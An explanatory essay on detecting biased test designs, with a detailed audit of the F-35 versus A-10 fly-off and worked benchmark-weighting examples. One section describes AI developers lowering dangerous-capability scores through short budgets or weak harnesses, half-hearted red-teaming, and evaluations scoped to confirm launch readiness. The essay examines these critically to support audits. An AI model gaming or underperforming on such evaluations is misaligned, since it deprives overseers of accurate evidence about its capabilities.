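# How to detect test designs that favour one system in comparative procurement tests and AI capability evaluations

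## What it means for a test design to favour one system

A comparative test is one that people use to choose one system over another, or to judge a system against a human baseline, a predecessor or a threshold. Armed forces run such tests before they buy an aircraft or a bomb. Drug companies run them to compare a new medicine with an old one, and AI developers run them to compare a new model with a rival's or to check whether it has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. All of these tests depend on design choices, which are everything the test's designers decide: the scenarios (the situations or tasks in which the systems compete), the weight of each scenario in the final score, the time allowed, the people who take part, the equipment and the scoring rules.

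Testers can record every number correctly and still produce a result that their design settled beforehand. Medical researchers have written about this for decades. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* lists study design, analysis and presentation among the things that can bias a result. *HARLOT plc*, a satire by Sackett and Oxman (2003) in the medical journal BMJ, advertised a company specialising in positive results "without actually Lying". Ordinary quality checks don't seem to catch the problem. According to *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, earlier studies found industry-funded trials no worse in method than other trials, although industry funding is associated with positive results across many fields of medicine. Some of that association probably arises because companies don't publish their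 failures, so design need not explain all of it.

### The lead and the design advantage

Call the two systems A and B. Let A_s and B_s be their scores on scenario s, and let w_s be the share of the total that the scenario carries, so that the weights add up to 1. The measured lead of A over B is then

D = Σ w_s × (A_s − B_s)

with the sum running over all scenarios. A positive D puts A ahead. A scenario that the testers left out has a weight of zero, so the formula covers omission as well as weighting.

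The scores also depend on the test design, including the budget and the participants. The budget is the time, tokens (units of text that a language model reads and writes), attempts or money that the testers allow for a scenario. The participants are the operators, the opponents, the human baselines and the version of the system entered.

To say that a design favours A, an auditor needs something to compare it with. The reference design is the one that the stated purpose of the test calls for. The design advantage is the difference between the two leads:

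design advantage = D (actual design) − D (reference design)

It is the part of the measured lead that would disappear if the testers switched to the reference design.

Suppose system A scores 80 and 50 on two scenarios, and system B scores 60 and 70. A is 20 points better on the first and 20 points worse on the second, so which system gets the higher overall score depends on the weights given to the two scenarios.

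| Weights (first / second scenario) | A's total | B's total | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 75 / 25 | 72.5 | 62.5 | +10 |
| 25 / 75 | 57.5 | 67.5 | −10 |

With weights of 75 and 25, A leads by 10 points. Whether that lead is a design advantage depends on how often the buyer expects to meet each situation. If the buyer expects to meet both equally often, the reference design has equal weights and the whole lead is a product of the design. If the buyer expects the first situation three times out of four, 75 and 25 are the right weights and the design advantage is zero. A test with equal weights would then favour B by 10 points, even though the two systems would tie, because equal weights are right only when both situations matter equally often.

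A time limit can produce the same lead without any change to the weights. Suppose B needs an hour to reach 70 on the second scenario, but the testers stop the clock after twenty minutes, when B stands at 50 and A has already finished. Under equal weights, A now leads by 10. If the testers change the weights and also stop the clock early, the lead is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 0 = 15, although each change alone produced a lead of 10. The effects of separate design choices therefore don't simply add up, and an auditor has to reverse all the changes together to measure their total effect.

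A design advantage is a systematic error, which makes it different from bad luck. *Key concepts for informed health choices. 2.1* (Oxman, Chalmers and Dahlgren, 2023) describes a fair comparison as one designed to minimise both systematic and random errors. More runs reduce the random error but not the design advantage. If anything, they make the skewed lead look more trustworthy by narrowing its error bars.

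Real rankings are about as sensitive as the toy example. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked more than 55 language models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. Six different models came first in at least one of those rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a similar experiment with sets of 1,000 questions, drawn 100 times under each of four sampling rules. Changing the mix of questions could leave the broad order of the leaderboard intact while individual pairs of models swapped places. This should worry a buyer choosing between two final candidates, because a stable leaderboard is rather weak evidence that the order of those two is stable.

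### Identical conditions and fair conditions

A test can favour one system even when both face the same conditions. Identical conditions rule out only some kinds of favour, such as giving one side more time. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, used the same tasks for every model, and seven of its eight tasks require relating two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this format suits Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, because they have a built-in mechanism for relating texts. They think that other tasks, equally plausible and practical, might have encouraged different architectures.

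Drug trials can favour one side in the same way through the choice of comparator, the drug or system against which testers measure the favoured one. The James Lind Library's *Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties* describes eight company-sponsored trials of newer drugs for schizophrenia. All of them compared the new drug with a fixed high dose, 20 mg a day, of an older drug, haloperidol, and patients on the new drugs predictably had fewer movement-related side effects. Random allocation can't fix this, because the problem is what the two groups received. The paper also gives the example of a meta-analysis in which the risk of vascular events on COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers, was 0.92 times the risk on diclofenac, which is no clear difference, but 1.57 times the risk on naproxen. A company can choose diclofenac as the comparator, run the trial impeccably and report that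 its drug is no more dangerous than the alternative.

Procurement law makes the same distinction. Belgium had barred any firm that did preparatory research for a public contract from bidding on that contract. In *Fabricom SA v Belgian State* (2005), the European Court of Justice held that equal treatment does not require an authority to treat such a firm like any other bidder, because the firm may start with an advantage. It also held that an automatic ban goes too far, and that the firm must have a chance to show that its experience could not distort competition. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn notes that a firm in this position might shape the terms of the contract in its own favour "even unintentionally". In American procurement law, this is a "biased ground rules" conflict, which PubKGroup defines as a firm using its work on one government contract to set the rules of competition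 for another. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on complaints from losing bidders, has upheld the exclusion of a bidder on this ground because a member of its team had helped to write the statement of work. The developer of an AI model is often in a similar position, because it also sets the tasks used to evaluate the model.

I doubt that any test design can avoid favouring some system, and the evidence from benchmarks supports that doubt.

 

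Dehghani and colleagues observe that every benchmark reflects a view of what is important, and that even simple averaging over tasks favours all-round models over a model that excels at one thing. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of how to measure social bias in language models, used four procedures to turn the same 200 propositions into test tasks. Of the 28 pairs of models, 9 changed order at least once. Several of those pairs were nearly tied, but for 5 of the 9, the confidence intervals for the difference between the two models lay on opposite sides of zero under different procedures. The paper adds that none of the four procedures recovers a true underlying ranking.

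The right test design depends on the test's stated purpose, and opposite designs can be correct for different purposes. For example, leaderboards for AI agents often mix the performance of the model with that of its harness, the software around it during the test (tools, memory management, prompts and retry rules). *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the model's share separately, and the resulting ranking may differ from the leaderboard's. A company that will buy the model and harness together should use the mixed score, while a researcher who wants to know which model is better should use a score that removes the harness's effect.

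A test's purpose is often vague enough that several reference designs fit it. An auditor can then compute the lead under each design and report the range. If A wins under all of them, the choice of system doesn't depend on which design is right. The auditor's own preferences can also affect the finding, because someone free to choose the reference design can make a design advantage appear or disappear. The safest approach is to take the reference design from a document written before the results came in.

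### Departure, effect and intent

Critics of a test often run three claims together:

- the design departs from its purpose;
- the departure changed the result;
- someone intended it.

A tester's intent to favour a system and an effect on the result can occur separately. A tester may drop a scenario to help system A and then find that A would have won anyway. A shortage of money may also limit the test in a way that wins A the contract, even though nobody intended it.

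GAO's *Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2005) provides the fullest illustration. In 2001 the US Air Force had Boeing and Lockheed Martin compete to develop a small guided bomb, and told them it would judge their capabilities against both fixed and moving targets. An internal document of January 2002 listed the moving-target phase as a strength for Lockheed and a weakness for Boeing. In May 2002 the Air Force deleted the moving-target requirements, and it later removed the matching evaluation criteria. Boeing won in August 2003, and the Air Force then set about adding the moving-target work to Boeing's contract without a competition. Darleen Druyun, a senior acquisition official who played a significant part in the process that led to the deletion, had meanwhile admitted that Boeing's hiring of her daughter and future son-in-law influenced her decisions affecting the company.

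The evidence for the three claims is uneven. The test clearly departed from the original plan, though the Air Force attributed this to funding constraints in a memorandum, and a buyer who can no longer afford a capability may have good reason to stop testing for it. On intent, Druyun admitted bias in general, but not that she had this requirement removed for Boeing's sake. The evidence of an effect is the weakest. GAO applied a legal presumption that once a biased official has taken a significant part, the agency must show that the loser suffered no harm, which the Air Force could not do. That rule is a sensible way to protect public contracts, but it doesn't measure the effect, and the decision contains no rescoring of the two firms with moving targets put back in.

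In *Guidehouse Inc* (2024), by contrast, GAO found no competitive harm to Guidehouse, the losing firm. A Defense Department employee who had worked for the consultancy Deloitte, and still held retirement savings from it, led the team that drafted a request for audit services and wrote up the two scenarios on which the bidders would compete. Deloitte won. But a director had chosen the scenarios, both dealt with problems well known to every contractor in the field, and the employee had copied the first draft of the work statement from Guidehouse's existing contract. The inquiry relied on the reports of a single colleague from the same drafting team, which may be a weakness, although GAO checked them against drafts, emails and meeting notes. The conflict of interest gave GAO a reason to examine the test design, but did not establish that the design favoured Deloitte.

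Definitions differ on whether favouring one system requires intent. *Principles of procurement*, Article 18 of the EU's 2014 directive on public contracts, treats competition as artificially narrowed where the authority designs the procurement "with the intention of unduly favouring or disadvantaging" certain firms. The medical definition of bias requires only that the results differ systematically from the truth. An auditor working from test data can usually say much more about systematic error than about intent.

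### When the low score is the favourable one

A seller wants a high score, but a developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons, may gain from a low one, because a score above the threshold can oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. In the formula, the threshold replaces system B. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the reference design would give the model 55, but a short budget and a clumsy harness lower the score to 45. The model's lead over the threshold moves from +5 to −5, a design advantage of −10. This negative value helps the developer, although the same two choices would have hurt it on a sales benchmark.

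A test of a model's safeguards can favour the model if the red team, a group hired to attack those safeguards, does so half-heartedly, because weak attacks make the safeguards look strong. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that red-teamers who work for the developer or hold its shares may lack the motivation to succeed. It proposes paying contractors a bonus for maximising the measured risk and paying bug-bounty participants only for attacks that work.

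*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further and argues that developers scope their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find failures. This is a plausible account of incentives, but it doesn't establish how far any particular score fell. The incentives can also conflict, since a developer that sells its model as a security tool has reasons both to want and to fear a high score on hacking tasks.

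A partial answer is to read dangerous-capability results as lower bounds. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends this because unknown prompting techniques or better software might draw out more capability. This works well for a high score, since a model that passes the threshold under a weak test has passed it. For a low score, evaluators still have to estimate the design advantage. The paper recommends conservative safety margins, and choosing their width requires an estimate of how much the design held the model back.

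### The order of an audit

An auditor starts with the documents, because they supply the reference design. In a case like the US comparison of the F-35 fighter with the older A-10 attack aircraft, the auditor finds out what the test was supposed to settle before looking at who won. The auditor then checks the scenarios, because their weights are the w_s of the formula and the lead can be recomputed in minutes if the separate scores are available. After that, the auditor checks the items, which are the single questions or tasks inside a scenario, because some may suit one developer's systems even at equal overall ability.

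The auditor next examines budgets and participants. These change the scores themselves, so checking them usually takes new runs or at least detailed logs. The auditor then compares tests by sponsor, which can reveal a bias across many tests that no single test would show. Intent comes last because the evidence for it depends on what the earlier steps find, especially what the testers knew about each system's strengths when they made their choices and what else they had the resources to do.

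## Auditing the documents: the F-35 and A-10 comparison test

The A-10 is a slow, armoured attack aircraft that entered service with the US Air Force in 1977 to destroy Soviet tanks. The F-35 is a stealth fighter, and in February 2016 the US Secretary of Defense announced that it would replace the A-10 squadron by squadron. Congress wanted the two aircraft compared before that happened, and the Pentagon flew the tests in 2018 and 2019. The case suits a document audit because Congress put the purpose in writing, details of one week's schedule became public, and the testers admitted many of the test's limits in their report. But the Pentagon has blacked out the scores, so an auditor can often tell which aircraft a design choice probably helped, but not by how much.

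### Five documents

An auditor should try to obtain five documents:

1. the mandate, which gives the purpose of the test;
2. the approved plan, which shows how the testers intended to serve that purpose;
3. the schedule, with the actual events, equipment and crews;
4. the record of deviations from the plan;
5. the final report, with the testers' results and reasons.

The next step is to list every design choice in the schedule and the report, and note for each one what the test's purpose called for, what reason the testers gave, which system the choice probably helped, and how good the evidence is.

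Section 134 of *Public Law 114–328* (2016), a U.S. defence authorisation act, required the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to examine "the capabilities of the F–35A and A–10C aircraft" in three missions. In close air support, aircraft attack enemies who are near friendly troops. In combat search and rescue, they find and protect a downed crew until someone can pick them up. An airborne forward air controller finds targets and directs other aircraft onto them. The result mattered because the Air Force could not retire any A-10 until 90 days after its Secretary had sent Congress a response to the test office's report.

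Congress named the missions but set no scenarios. The Heritage Foundation's *F-35 vs. A-10 Flyoff Poses More Questions* pointed out before the test that the law left open how the Pentagon would frame the comparison. A much fuller description appears in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 114-255*, in which the Armed Services Committee explained its own draft of the provision. As a minimum, the committee wanted:

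- enemy forces close to friendly ones, with pilots identifying both by eye, by day and by night;
- deception and poor visibility;
- long periods over the target;
- low-altitude attacks, including gunfire;
- simulated hits on the aircraft from small arms and light anti-aircraft weapons.

The committee's list has two weaknesses as a reference design, even though the committee wrote it before anyone had flown. Congress did not put the list into the law, and several items on it (low flying, gunfire, surviving hits) are things the A-10 was built to do. Fino, in an article published by the Air Force's Air University, notes that Martha McSally, who introduced legislation for the test in the House of Representatives, was a former A-10 combat pilot. An auditor should therefore use both the law alone and the committee's list as reference designs, and put more trust in an objection that holds under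 both.

The approved plan is the hardest document to identify. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog, obtained the schedule for one week in July 2018. In POGO's *Close Air Support Fly-Off Farce*, Dan Grazier wrote that an earlier head of the test office had drawn up a detailed plan with hard-to-find, defended targets, and that a new head then approved a much simpler one. The test office later conceded that the testers hadn't completely followed the plan it had approved. If POGO is right, there may have been two approved plans, and following the later one would be weak evidence that the test was fair. An auditor should therefore ask for every dated version of the plan.

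Defense Daily reports that testing began in April 2018, paused while A-10s supported combat operations, and ended in March 2019 with the last third of the flying. The F-35s and A-10s flew 69 sorties (each one flight by one aircraft), totalling 117.5 hours. The test office dated its report February 2022. POGO requested a copy that April, sued when it got no answer, and published a heavily redacted version in 2023. The fullest account of the unredacted passages is The War Zone's *A-10 Vs F-35 Close Air Support Flyoff Report Finally Emerges* (2023).

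### Targets, troops and threats

On the first day of POGO's schedule, at Yuma in Arizona, pilots were to attack wrecked vehicles, shipping containers and one remote-controlled moving vehicle, all in flat open desert. POGO argues that pilots can see such targets from 15,000 feet, and that the test therefore hid the F-35's restricted cockpit view and poorer video image. The War Zone agrees about the image, and adds that flying low and slow helps A-10 pilots find concealed enemies. The test office called the setting "a simplified representation of typical combat environments".

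Open desert made the job easier for the pilots of both aircraft, as POGO acknowledged in 2023. But easier searches give more help to the aircraft that is worse at finding targets, so testing in open desert probably favoured the F-35. A few paired flights against camouflaged targets would have measured the effect, but POGO's schedule contains none.

POGO's most serious objection is that the test included no ground troops. Grazier argues that the pilots therefore never had to tell friend from enemy, and that the exercise was closer to interdiction, which means attacking enemy forces before they reach friendly ones. The test office attributed the absence mainly to range safety restrictions. Defense One's *The A-10 and F-35 competed in close air support tests years ago* quotes the office as writing that the lack of troops doesn't "invalidate the conclusions of this report", although judging later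 improvements might need a more dynamic environment.

Grazier finds the safety explanation odd because the testers used real (though inert) weapons on only one day. Low-flying jets and targeting lasers may also endanger people on a range, so the explanation isn't absurd, but he names two large army and marine training areas where the testers could have worked with manoeuvring units. The definition of the mission offers a partial defence. The War Zone notes that the US military counts attacks as close air support even when the controller on the ground can't see the target, and suggests that the test mostly reproduced that kind. Still, the mission exists to support troops, so leaving them out is hard to justify under either reference design. The omission probably helped the F-35 if the A-10's pilots are better at telling friend from foe by eye, which the test didn't examine.

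For the last 20 minutes of each hour at Yuma, the testers imposed an altitude limit of 10,000 feet to represent low cloud. POGO calls this unrealistic because clouds at 1,000 feet are common in Europe and much of Asia, and it says the A-10 can manoeuvre beneath them but the F-35 cannot. Neither POGO nor The War Zone reports any reply from the test office. The two aircraft would differ under a 1,000-foot ceiling, so a buyer can learn very little about bad weather from a test with a ceiling ten times higher, and the error favours the F-35. The committee had asked for low-altitude attacks, but the other 40 minutes of each hour may have allowed them, so the ceiling alone doesn't show that the testers ignored the request.

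One large choice went against the F-35. The testers flew only in low-threat and medium-threat conditions and left out high-threat missions, with dense modern missile defences and enemy fighters, where stealth matters most. They left these out because the F-35 was facing those threats in its own operational test and because the A-10 was not designed for such missions. An Air Force spokesperson told Defense One that the A-10 "is not survivable in a highly-contested future fight", and a buyer who expects that kind of war would say the omission favoured the A-10.

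The law partly supports the testers here, because Congress had asked for the F-35's operational test results and the comparison in the same report, which would have given readers the high-threat evidence too. In a statement to Congress, DOT&E (2021) still planned to publish the two together once it had finished the simulator tests. But the comparison report is dated February 2022, and the F-35's operational test didn't end until September 2023. DOT&E published those results in February 2024, so for two years the comparison report existed without the high-threat results that would have shown the F-35's main strength.

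The medium-threat flights are harder to judge. POGO says the simulated missile defences at China Lake, a naval range in California, lacked the long-wavelength radars that Russia and China use to find stealth aircraft, which would favour the F-35. The test office says these scenarios had only a limited set of missiles and no enemy aircraft, which would favour the A-10. Both descriptions may be accurate. The unredacted text gives almost no detail about the simulated threats, so outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger.

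### Time, sorties and weapons

According to POGO's schedule, each flight at Yuma had one hour to attack targets, and this equal limit helped the F-35. The A-10 can stay over a battlefield more than twice as long as the F-35, according to POGO, and troops in a long fight need aircraft that stay. The test office wrote that time over the target "can be a key contributor" to success in all three missions, and the committee had asked for long periods over the target. An equal hour is fair for measuring how quickly a pilot finds and hits a target, but it can't show what happens in the second hour, when one aircraft may have left (a later section covers time limits that reverse a ranking).

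The choice of measures pointed the same way. For each mission the test office named two critical measures:

- targeting time and engagement time for close air support;
- the time to generate a briefing and the time to correlate it with the target for forward air control;
- coordination time and recovery time for rescue.

The testers also considered other factors, but all six critical measures are speeds, so an aircraft gets no credit on them for being able to stay for hours and attack repeatedly.

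Over the whole test, the A-10s flew more close air support and forward air control sorties than the F-35s did, and POGO's own account of the first day lists one pair of F-35s and two pairs of A-10s. POGO was therefore wrong to object that the two aircraft had equal numbers of sorties although the A-10 had shown in combat that it could fly three times as often. A better objection is that the schedule did not test how many sorties each aircraft could fly in a day, an omission that would favour an aircraft that spends more time in maintenance. Even with this design, the test seems to have produced one result in the A-10's favour. A partly redacted passage indicates that the F-35 would need more sorties than the A-10 to attack the same number of targets in low-threat conditions. The test office wrote that in contested airspace the number would depend on plans for suppressing the air defences.

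The weapon loads show why an auditor should check a critic's details. According to POGO, the A-10 carried 400 of a possible 1,174 cannon rounds, about a third of its capacity, while the F-35 carried its full 181. The partial load hurts the A-10 if the number of gun attacks matters. The F-35 carried one 500-pound bomb instead of two, and POGO thinks the testers wanted a lighter, more agile aircraft. But halving the bomb load also halves the number of bomb attacks, which can hurt the F-35. POGO describes the A-10's two bombs as laser-guided in its summary of the day but as unguided in its list of objections, and it bases an accusation on their being unguided. That accusation deserves no weight until someone produces the loading sheets, which would settle the matter.

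### Pilots and radios

At the time, F-35 pilots were not required to train for rescue or forward air control. To reduce the effect of this shortfall, the testers staffed the "majority of the trials" with F-35 pilots who had previously qualified for those missions in the A-10 or another aircraft. Grazier objects that an operational test should use typical operators, and the typical F-35 pilot doesn't train for these missions. POGO's *F-35 and A-10 Close Air Support Flyoff Report* (2023) adds that the Air Force had set no such requirements for 2023 or 2024 either.

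Whether this choice of pilots was a fault depends on the purpose of the test. The law called for a comparison of the aircraft's capabilities, and for that purpose it makes sense to give both aircraft pilots who know the job. But a general deciding whether the existing F-35 squadrons could take over next year would want a test with ordinary F-35 pilots, and for that decision the testers' choice favoured the F-35. Experience in the aircraft being tested favoured the A-10, because the A-10 pilots had most of their flying hours in the A-10, while many of the F-35 pilots' hours were in the F-16 or A-10. The testers may have over-corrected or under-corrected, and separate results for pilots with and without A-10 experience would help to show which.

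The law names the F-35A, but POGO's schedule lists four F-35Bs for a rescue mission. The F-35B, the version for short take-offs and vertical landings, has no built-in gun. The flight logs would show whether the testers flew an aircraft that Congress hadn't asked about, possibly to the F-35's disadvantage, or POGO made a mistake.

The best evidence that the test design favoured the F-35A is its reliance on voice communication. The F-35A had a limited ability to exchange digital data with people on the ground, so the testers used voice almost entirely for both aircraft, apparently to make the contest even. A-10 pilots therefore had to do without their aircraft's good digital links, including a system that sends video to troops on the ground. The test office wrote that this "likely slowed down A-10C performance timelines" in close air support and forward air control, compared with the F-35A.

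This admission is unusually useful because it comes from the office responsible for the report, which had no obvious reason to invent a handicap for the A-10, and because it concerns the same kind of measure that the office had called critical. A buyer wants to know how each aircraft performs with the equipment it will carry in war. Requiring both to use voice made their conditions identical by removing a real advantage that one aircraft had. An auditor with the timings could calculate how many seconds the digital links would have to save to change the ranking, then measure the actual saving on a few new flights.

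### How the testers scored the attacks

Most attacks used simulated weapons. Grazier writes that officials judged them from cockpit video and the accounts of pilots and people on the ground, which left the officials room to manipulate the results, but he gives no example of anyone doing so. Self-reports can favour either aircraft, depending on which one the person reporting hopes will do better, and several of the F-35's pilots had spent years flying the A-10. An auditor would want to know whether the scorers knew which aircraft they were judging, and whether two scorers working separately reached the same result.

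Simulating gunfire may have given the F-35 a more definite advantage by hiding its gun's known accuracy problems. The test office recommended that the Pentagon "fix the F-35A gun", but a simulated burst can't miss because of a faulty gun unless the scorers build the fault into the simulation. The fault mattered for what the test could reveal in 2018, but it matters less for a decision today, since Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, told Defense Daily in 2023 that it had updated the gun in more than 95 percent of the aircraft in service.

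The testers also failed to record the distance between aircraft and target when pilots generated target coordinates. A-10 pilots usually flew closer, and the test office wrote that this could explain some of the difference in location error. Without the distances, nobody can separate the effect of sensor quality from the effect of flying closer. The omission doesn't clearly favour either aircraft, because a buyer interested in the whole system might want to credit the A-10 for its tactics.

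### Why broken pairs matter

The testers had planned matched pairs, in which an A-10 and an F-35 fly the same event under conditions as similar as possible. They didn't fly all the planned sorties, and some of the 69 they flew had no partner. An auditor could have found the lack of full pairing from the total alone, since an odd number of sorties can't all be paired.

Suppose the time an aircraft needs on event i is its own typical time plus an amount c_i that depends on the conditions, such as the light, the target and the controller on the ground. For a matched pair,

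A-10 time − F-35 time = (a + c_i) − (f + c_i) = a − f

apart from random error. The conditions cancel. When an A-10 flies without a partner, its c_i stays in the A-10's average and nothing removes it.

In an invented example, both aircraft need 4 minutes by day and 8 by night, so neither is better. Each flies five sorties by day and five by night, and the A-10 then flies five more.

| A-10's extra sorties | A-10's average | F-35's average | Apparent result |
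|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 min | 6 min | Tie |
| Five by night | 6 min 40 s | 6 min | F-35 faster by 40 s |
| Five by day | 5 min 20 s | 6 min | A-10 faster by 40 s |

The larger number of A-10 sorties could thus have helped either aircraft. What matters is the conditions in which the A-10 flew them.

Pairing also reduces random error. If single timings have a standard deviation s, and the two timings in a pair have a correlation r, the standard error of the average difference over n pairs is s√(2(1 − r)/n). Without pairing it is s√(2/n). With r = 0.75, pairing halves the error, which would otherwise take four times as many flights. The comparison had only 69 sorties. If the testers had spread them evenly over two aircraft, three missions and two threat levels, each combination would have had fewer than six. One sortie can contain several attacks, so there may have been more timings than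 sorties, but attacks by the same pilot on the same day aren't independent.

An auditor with the data should calculate the lead from complete pairs only, calculate it again from all sorties after adjusting for the conditions, and see whether the two agree. The auditor should also find out why flights are missing. If an F-35 missed its slot because it had broken down, dropping the event hides a weakness of the F-35, but if the A-10s had left for a war, their absence is little evidence about either aircraft. Finally, the auditor should check whether the two aircraft alternate in flying first, as they would in a good design. In POGO's schedule, the F-35s fly one rescue mission first and the A-10s repeat it, which gives the rescue crews practice before the A-10s arrive.

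The test office maintained that the samples were sufficient and that the gaps "do not detract from the value of the data". The War Zone found no further justification in the unredacted text. The claim may be right, since a large difference can still be detectable when a few trials with one aircraft have no matching trial with the other, but readers cannot check it.

### Auditing POGO

Most of these objections come from POGO, which says it lobbied for the test for several years and will keep lobbying for the A-10. An earlier POGO article praised Congress for keeping the aircraft in service until the F-35 finished its operational test. The Air Force was not neutral either. Its chief of staff had called the proposed comparison a "silly exercise", and The War Zone describes earlier instances of the Air Force manipulating data to make the A-10 look bad.

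POGO's 2018 article also judged only a small part of the test. It criticised the test as quick, with four days of flying, but testing had begun in April and continued, with a break, until the following March. The test office's report later confirmed much of POGO's criticism of the scenarios, including the lack of ground troops and the simple environment. The altitude limit, the loads and the equal hour come from the schedule for that week, and the testers may have changed them afterwards.

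POGO's unnamed sources said that the Air Force had bypassed the F-35's operational test team and given the job of designing the test to a consultant from Tactical Air Support, a company that plays the enemy in air combat training. According to the test office's report, the test team led the comparison, and Inside Defense reported in 2018 that the team had conducted the July flights. Both accounts could be true, because a team can lead and fly a test that a consultant drafted. But it now looks doubtful that the team played no part in the design. POGO's claim that the consultant had a financial interest in the F-35 is also weak, because the company sold training to F-35 squadrons among other customers and would probably have kept selling it whichever aircraft won.

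POGO also predicted that Air Force leaders would "undoubtedly" go to Congress and announce that the F-35 had performed brilliantly. No such report followed in 2019. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Finishes F-35, A-10 Comparison Testing* (2019) presented the test as a way to start conversations about how to pair older and newer aircraft, and the unredacted text of the eventual report doesn't name a winner. The prediction wasn't entirely wrong, though, since Grazier told Federal News Network that Air Force officials had spent those years calling the F-35 much better.

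In 2023 POGO drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that an F-35 win would have appeared in the report's opening paragraph. This inference is weak because the Pentagon redacted the whole first bullet point of the executive summary, where such a statement would probably appear. According to the visible text, the F-35A was able to conduct all three missions in both threat levels, and The War Zone found no matching statement about the A-10. POGO also treats the long delay as a sign that the results disappointed the Air Force, but it is at least as likely that the comparison was late because the test office planned to publish it together with the delayed F-35 report.

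POGO also seems to have misread one result. In the passage that The War Zone quotes, the location errors are errors in the coordinates that pilots generated. POGO treats them as the distance by which GPS-guided weapons missed, and concludes that A-10 pilots were better at hitting targets. Coordinate errors would affect where a GPS-guided bomb lands, but they aren't a count of hits and misses.

### The choices side by side

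In the table, "strong" means that the test office's own words support the direction. "Moderate" means that a source other than POGO supports the choice or the mechanism, though nobody measured the effect. "Weak" means that the case rests on POGO alone or that the facts conflict.

| Design choice | What the purpose called for | Aircraft probably helped | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible targets in open desert | Realistic search, including deception | F-35 | Moderate |
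| No ground troops | Friendly and enemy forces close together | F-35 | Moderate |
| 10,000-foot ceiling | Low-altitude attacks | F-35 | Weak |
| No high-threat missions | Results from the F-35's own test alongside | A-10 | Strong |
| Limited missile defences | Threats the buyer expects | Disputed | Weak |
| One hour for each flight | Long periods over the target | F-35 | Moderate |
| More A-10 sorties, broken pairs | Matched conditions | Unknown | Strong that pairs broke, none on direction |
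| Reduced weapon loads | Normal combat loads | Mixed | Weak |
| F-35 pilots with A-10 experience | Skilled pilots, or typical ones | F-35, partly offset | Moderate |
| Voice communication only | Each aircraft's normal equipment | F-35 | Strong |
| Simulated weapons | Actual accuracy, including the gun's | F-35 | Moderate |
| Scoring by video and self-report | Independent scoring | Unknown | Weak |

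Seven rows lean towards the F-35 and one towards the A-10, but an auditor shouldn't add them up. The high-threat missions could outweigh the other rows for a buyer preparing for war with China but hardly matter to one fighting insurgents.

The redactions hide which aircraft did better on the six critical measures and by how much, so nobody outside the Pentagon can calculate how much the test design favoured either one. They also leave open whether the A-10's extra sorties were easy or hard, and whether the voice restriction only delayed it by a few seconds or changed the result. The timings for each sortie, with the conditions and the reason for each missing partner, would answer much of this. Measuring the effect of ground troops and hidden targets would still require new flights.

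## Checking whether the choice of scenarios decided the winner

Because of the Pentagon's redactions, auditors of the F-35 test could tell which system the design favoured but not by how much. Many benchmark developers publish a separate score for every scenario, so anyone can recalculate the result with a different selection or weighting of scenarios. An auditor can compare the mix of scenarios with the intended use, find the weight at which a different system would take the lead, and recalculate the result for every set of scenarios the testers could have chosen.

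In a hypothetical test, systems A and B have both run eight scenarios, numbers 1 to 4 by day and 5 to 8 at night.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score minus B's | +6 | +4 | +3 | +1 | −2 | −3 | −5 | −8 |

The differences add up to −4, so B leads by an average of half a point.

### Comparing the mix with the intended use

The auditor sorts the scenarios into the categories that the purpose documents use, such as day and night. For each category g, let q_g be its share of the test, p_g its share of the intended use, and d_g A's average lead in it. Then

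design advantage = Σ (q_g − p_g) × d_g

Suppose the buyer expects to work equally often by day and at night, but the testers give the day scenarios 75% of the weight. A leads B by an average of 3.5 points by day and trails by 4.5 at night, so B would lead by 0.5 points under equal weights. The extra day weight shifts the result towards A by 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875 points, and the reduced night weight shifts it by another 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125. The design advantage is therefore 2 points, which gives A a lead of 1.5.

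A test can give an ability more weight than its category labels suggest. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that the 20 categories in a leaderboard of how well language models call software functions behaved like seven. Another leaderboard averages six benchmarks, two of which (BBH and MMLU-Pro) ranked 4,576 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so the average counts much the same ability twice. An auditor can find such pairs by correlating the scenarios' scores across many systems. Double counting is a fault unless the intended use calls for the extra weight.

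### Break-even weights

Purpose documents rarely say that a buyer will work at night exactly half the time. The break-even weight shows how exact the estimate needs to be. If A's lead is d₁ in one category and d₂ in everything else, and the category has weight w, A's total lead is w × d₁ + (1 − w) × d₂. This is zero when

w = d₂ / (d₂ − d₁)

For the day scenarios, the break-even weight is w = −4.5 / (−4.5 − 3.5) = 56.25%. A buyer who thinks that day work is "about half" of the total can't safely choose either system on this evidence. The same formula works for a single scenario. Without scenario 8, A leads by an average of 4/7 of a point, so the break-even weight of scenario 8 is (4/7) / (4/7 + 8), or one fifteenth. B deserves to win only if that situation will make up more than one in fifteen of the buyer's cases.

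*StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online store, passes this check at the top of its ranking. Its total score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. The developers recalculated the ranking with 50% for business and 40% for reliability, and again with business results alone, and the top four models and the last one kept their places. Based on the published averages, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini 3.8 Flash once reliability carries about 31% of the weight, if the extra weight comes from business results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stays first even if all the business weight moves to reliability. The developers did not recalculate which models pass, because they had set the pass marks for the original weights. Auditors have the same problem with a test that uses a threshold, since changing the weights also changes what the threshold means.

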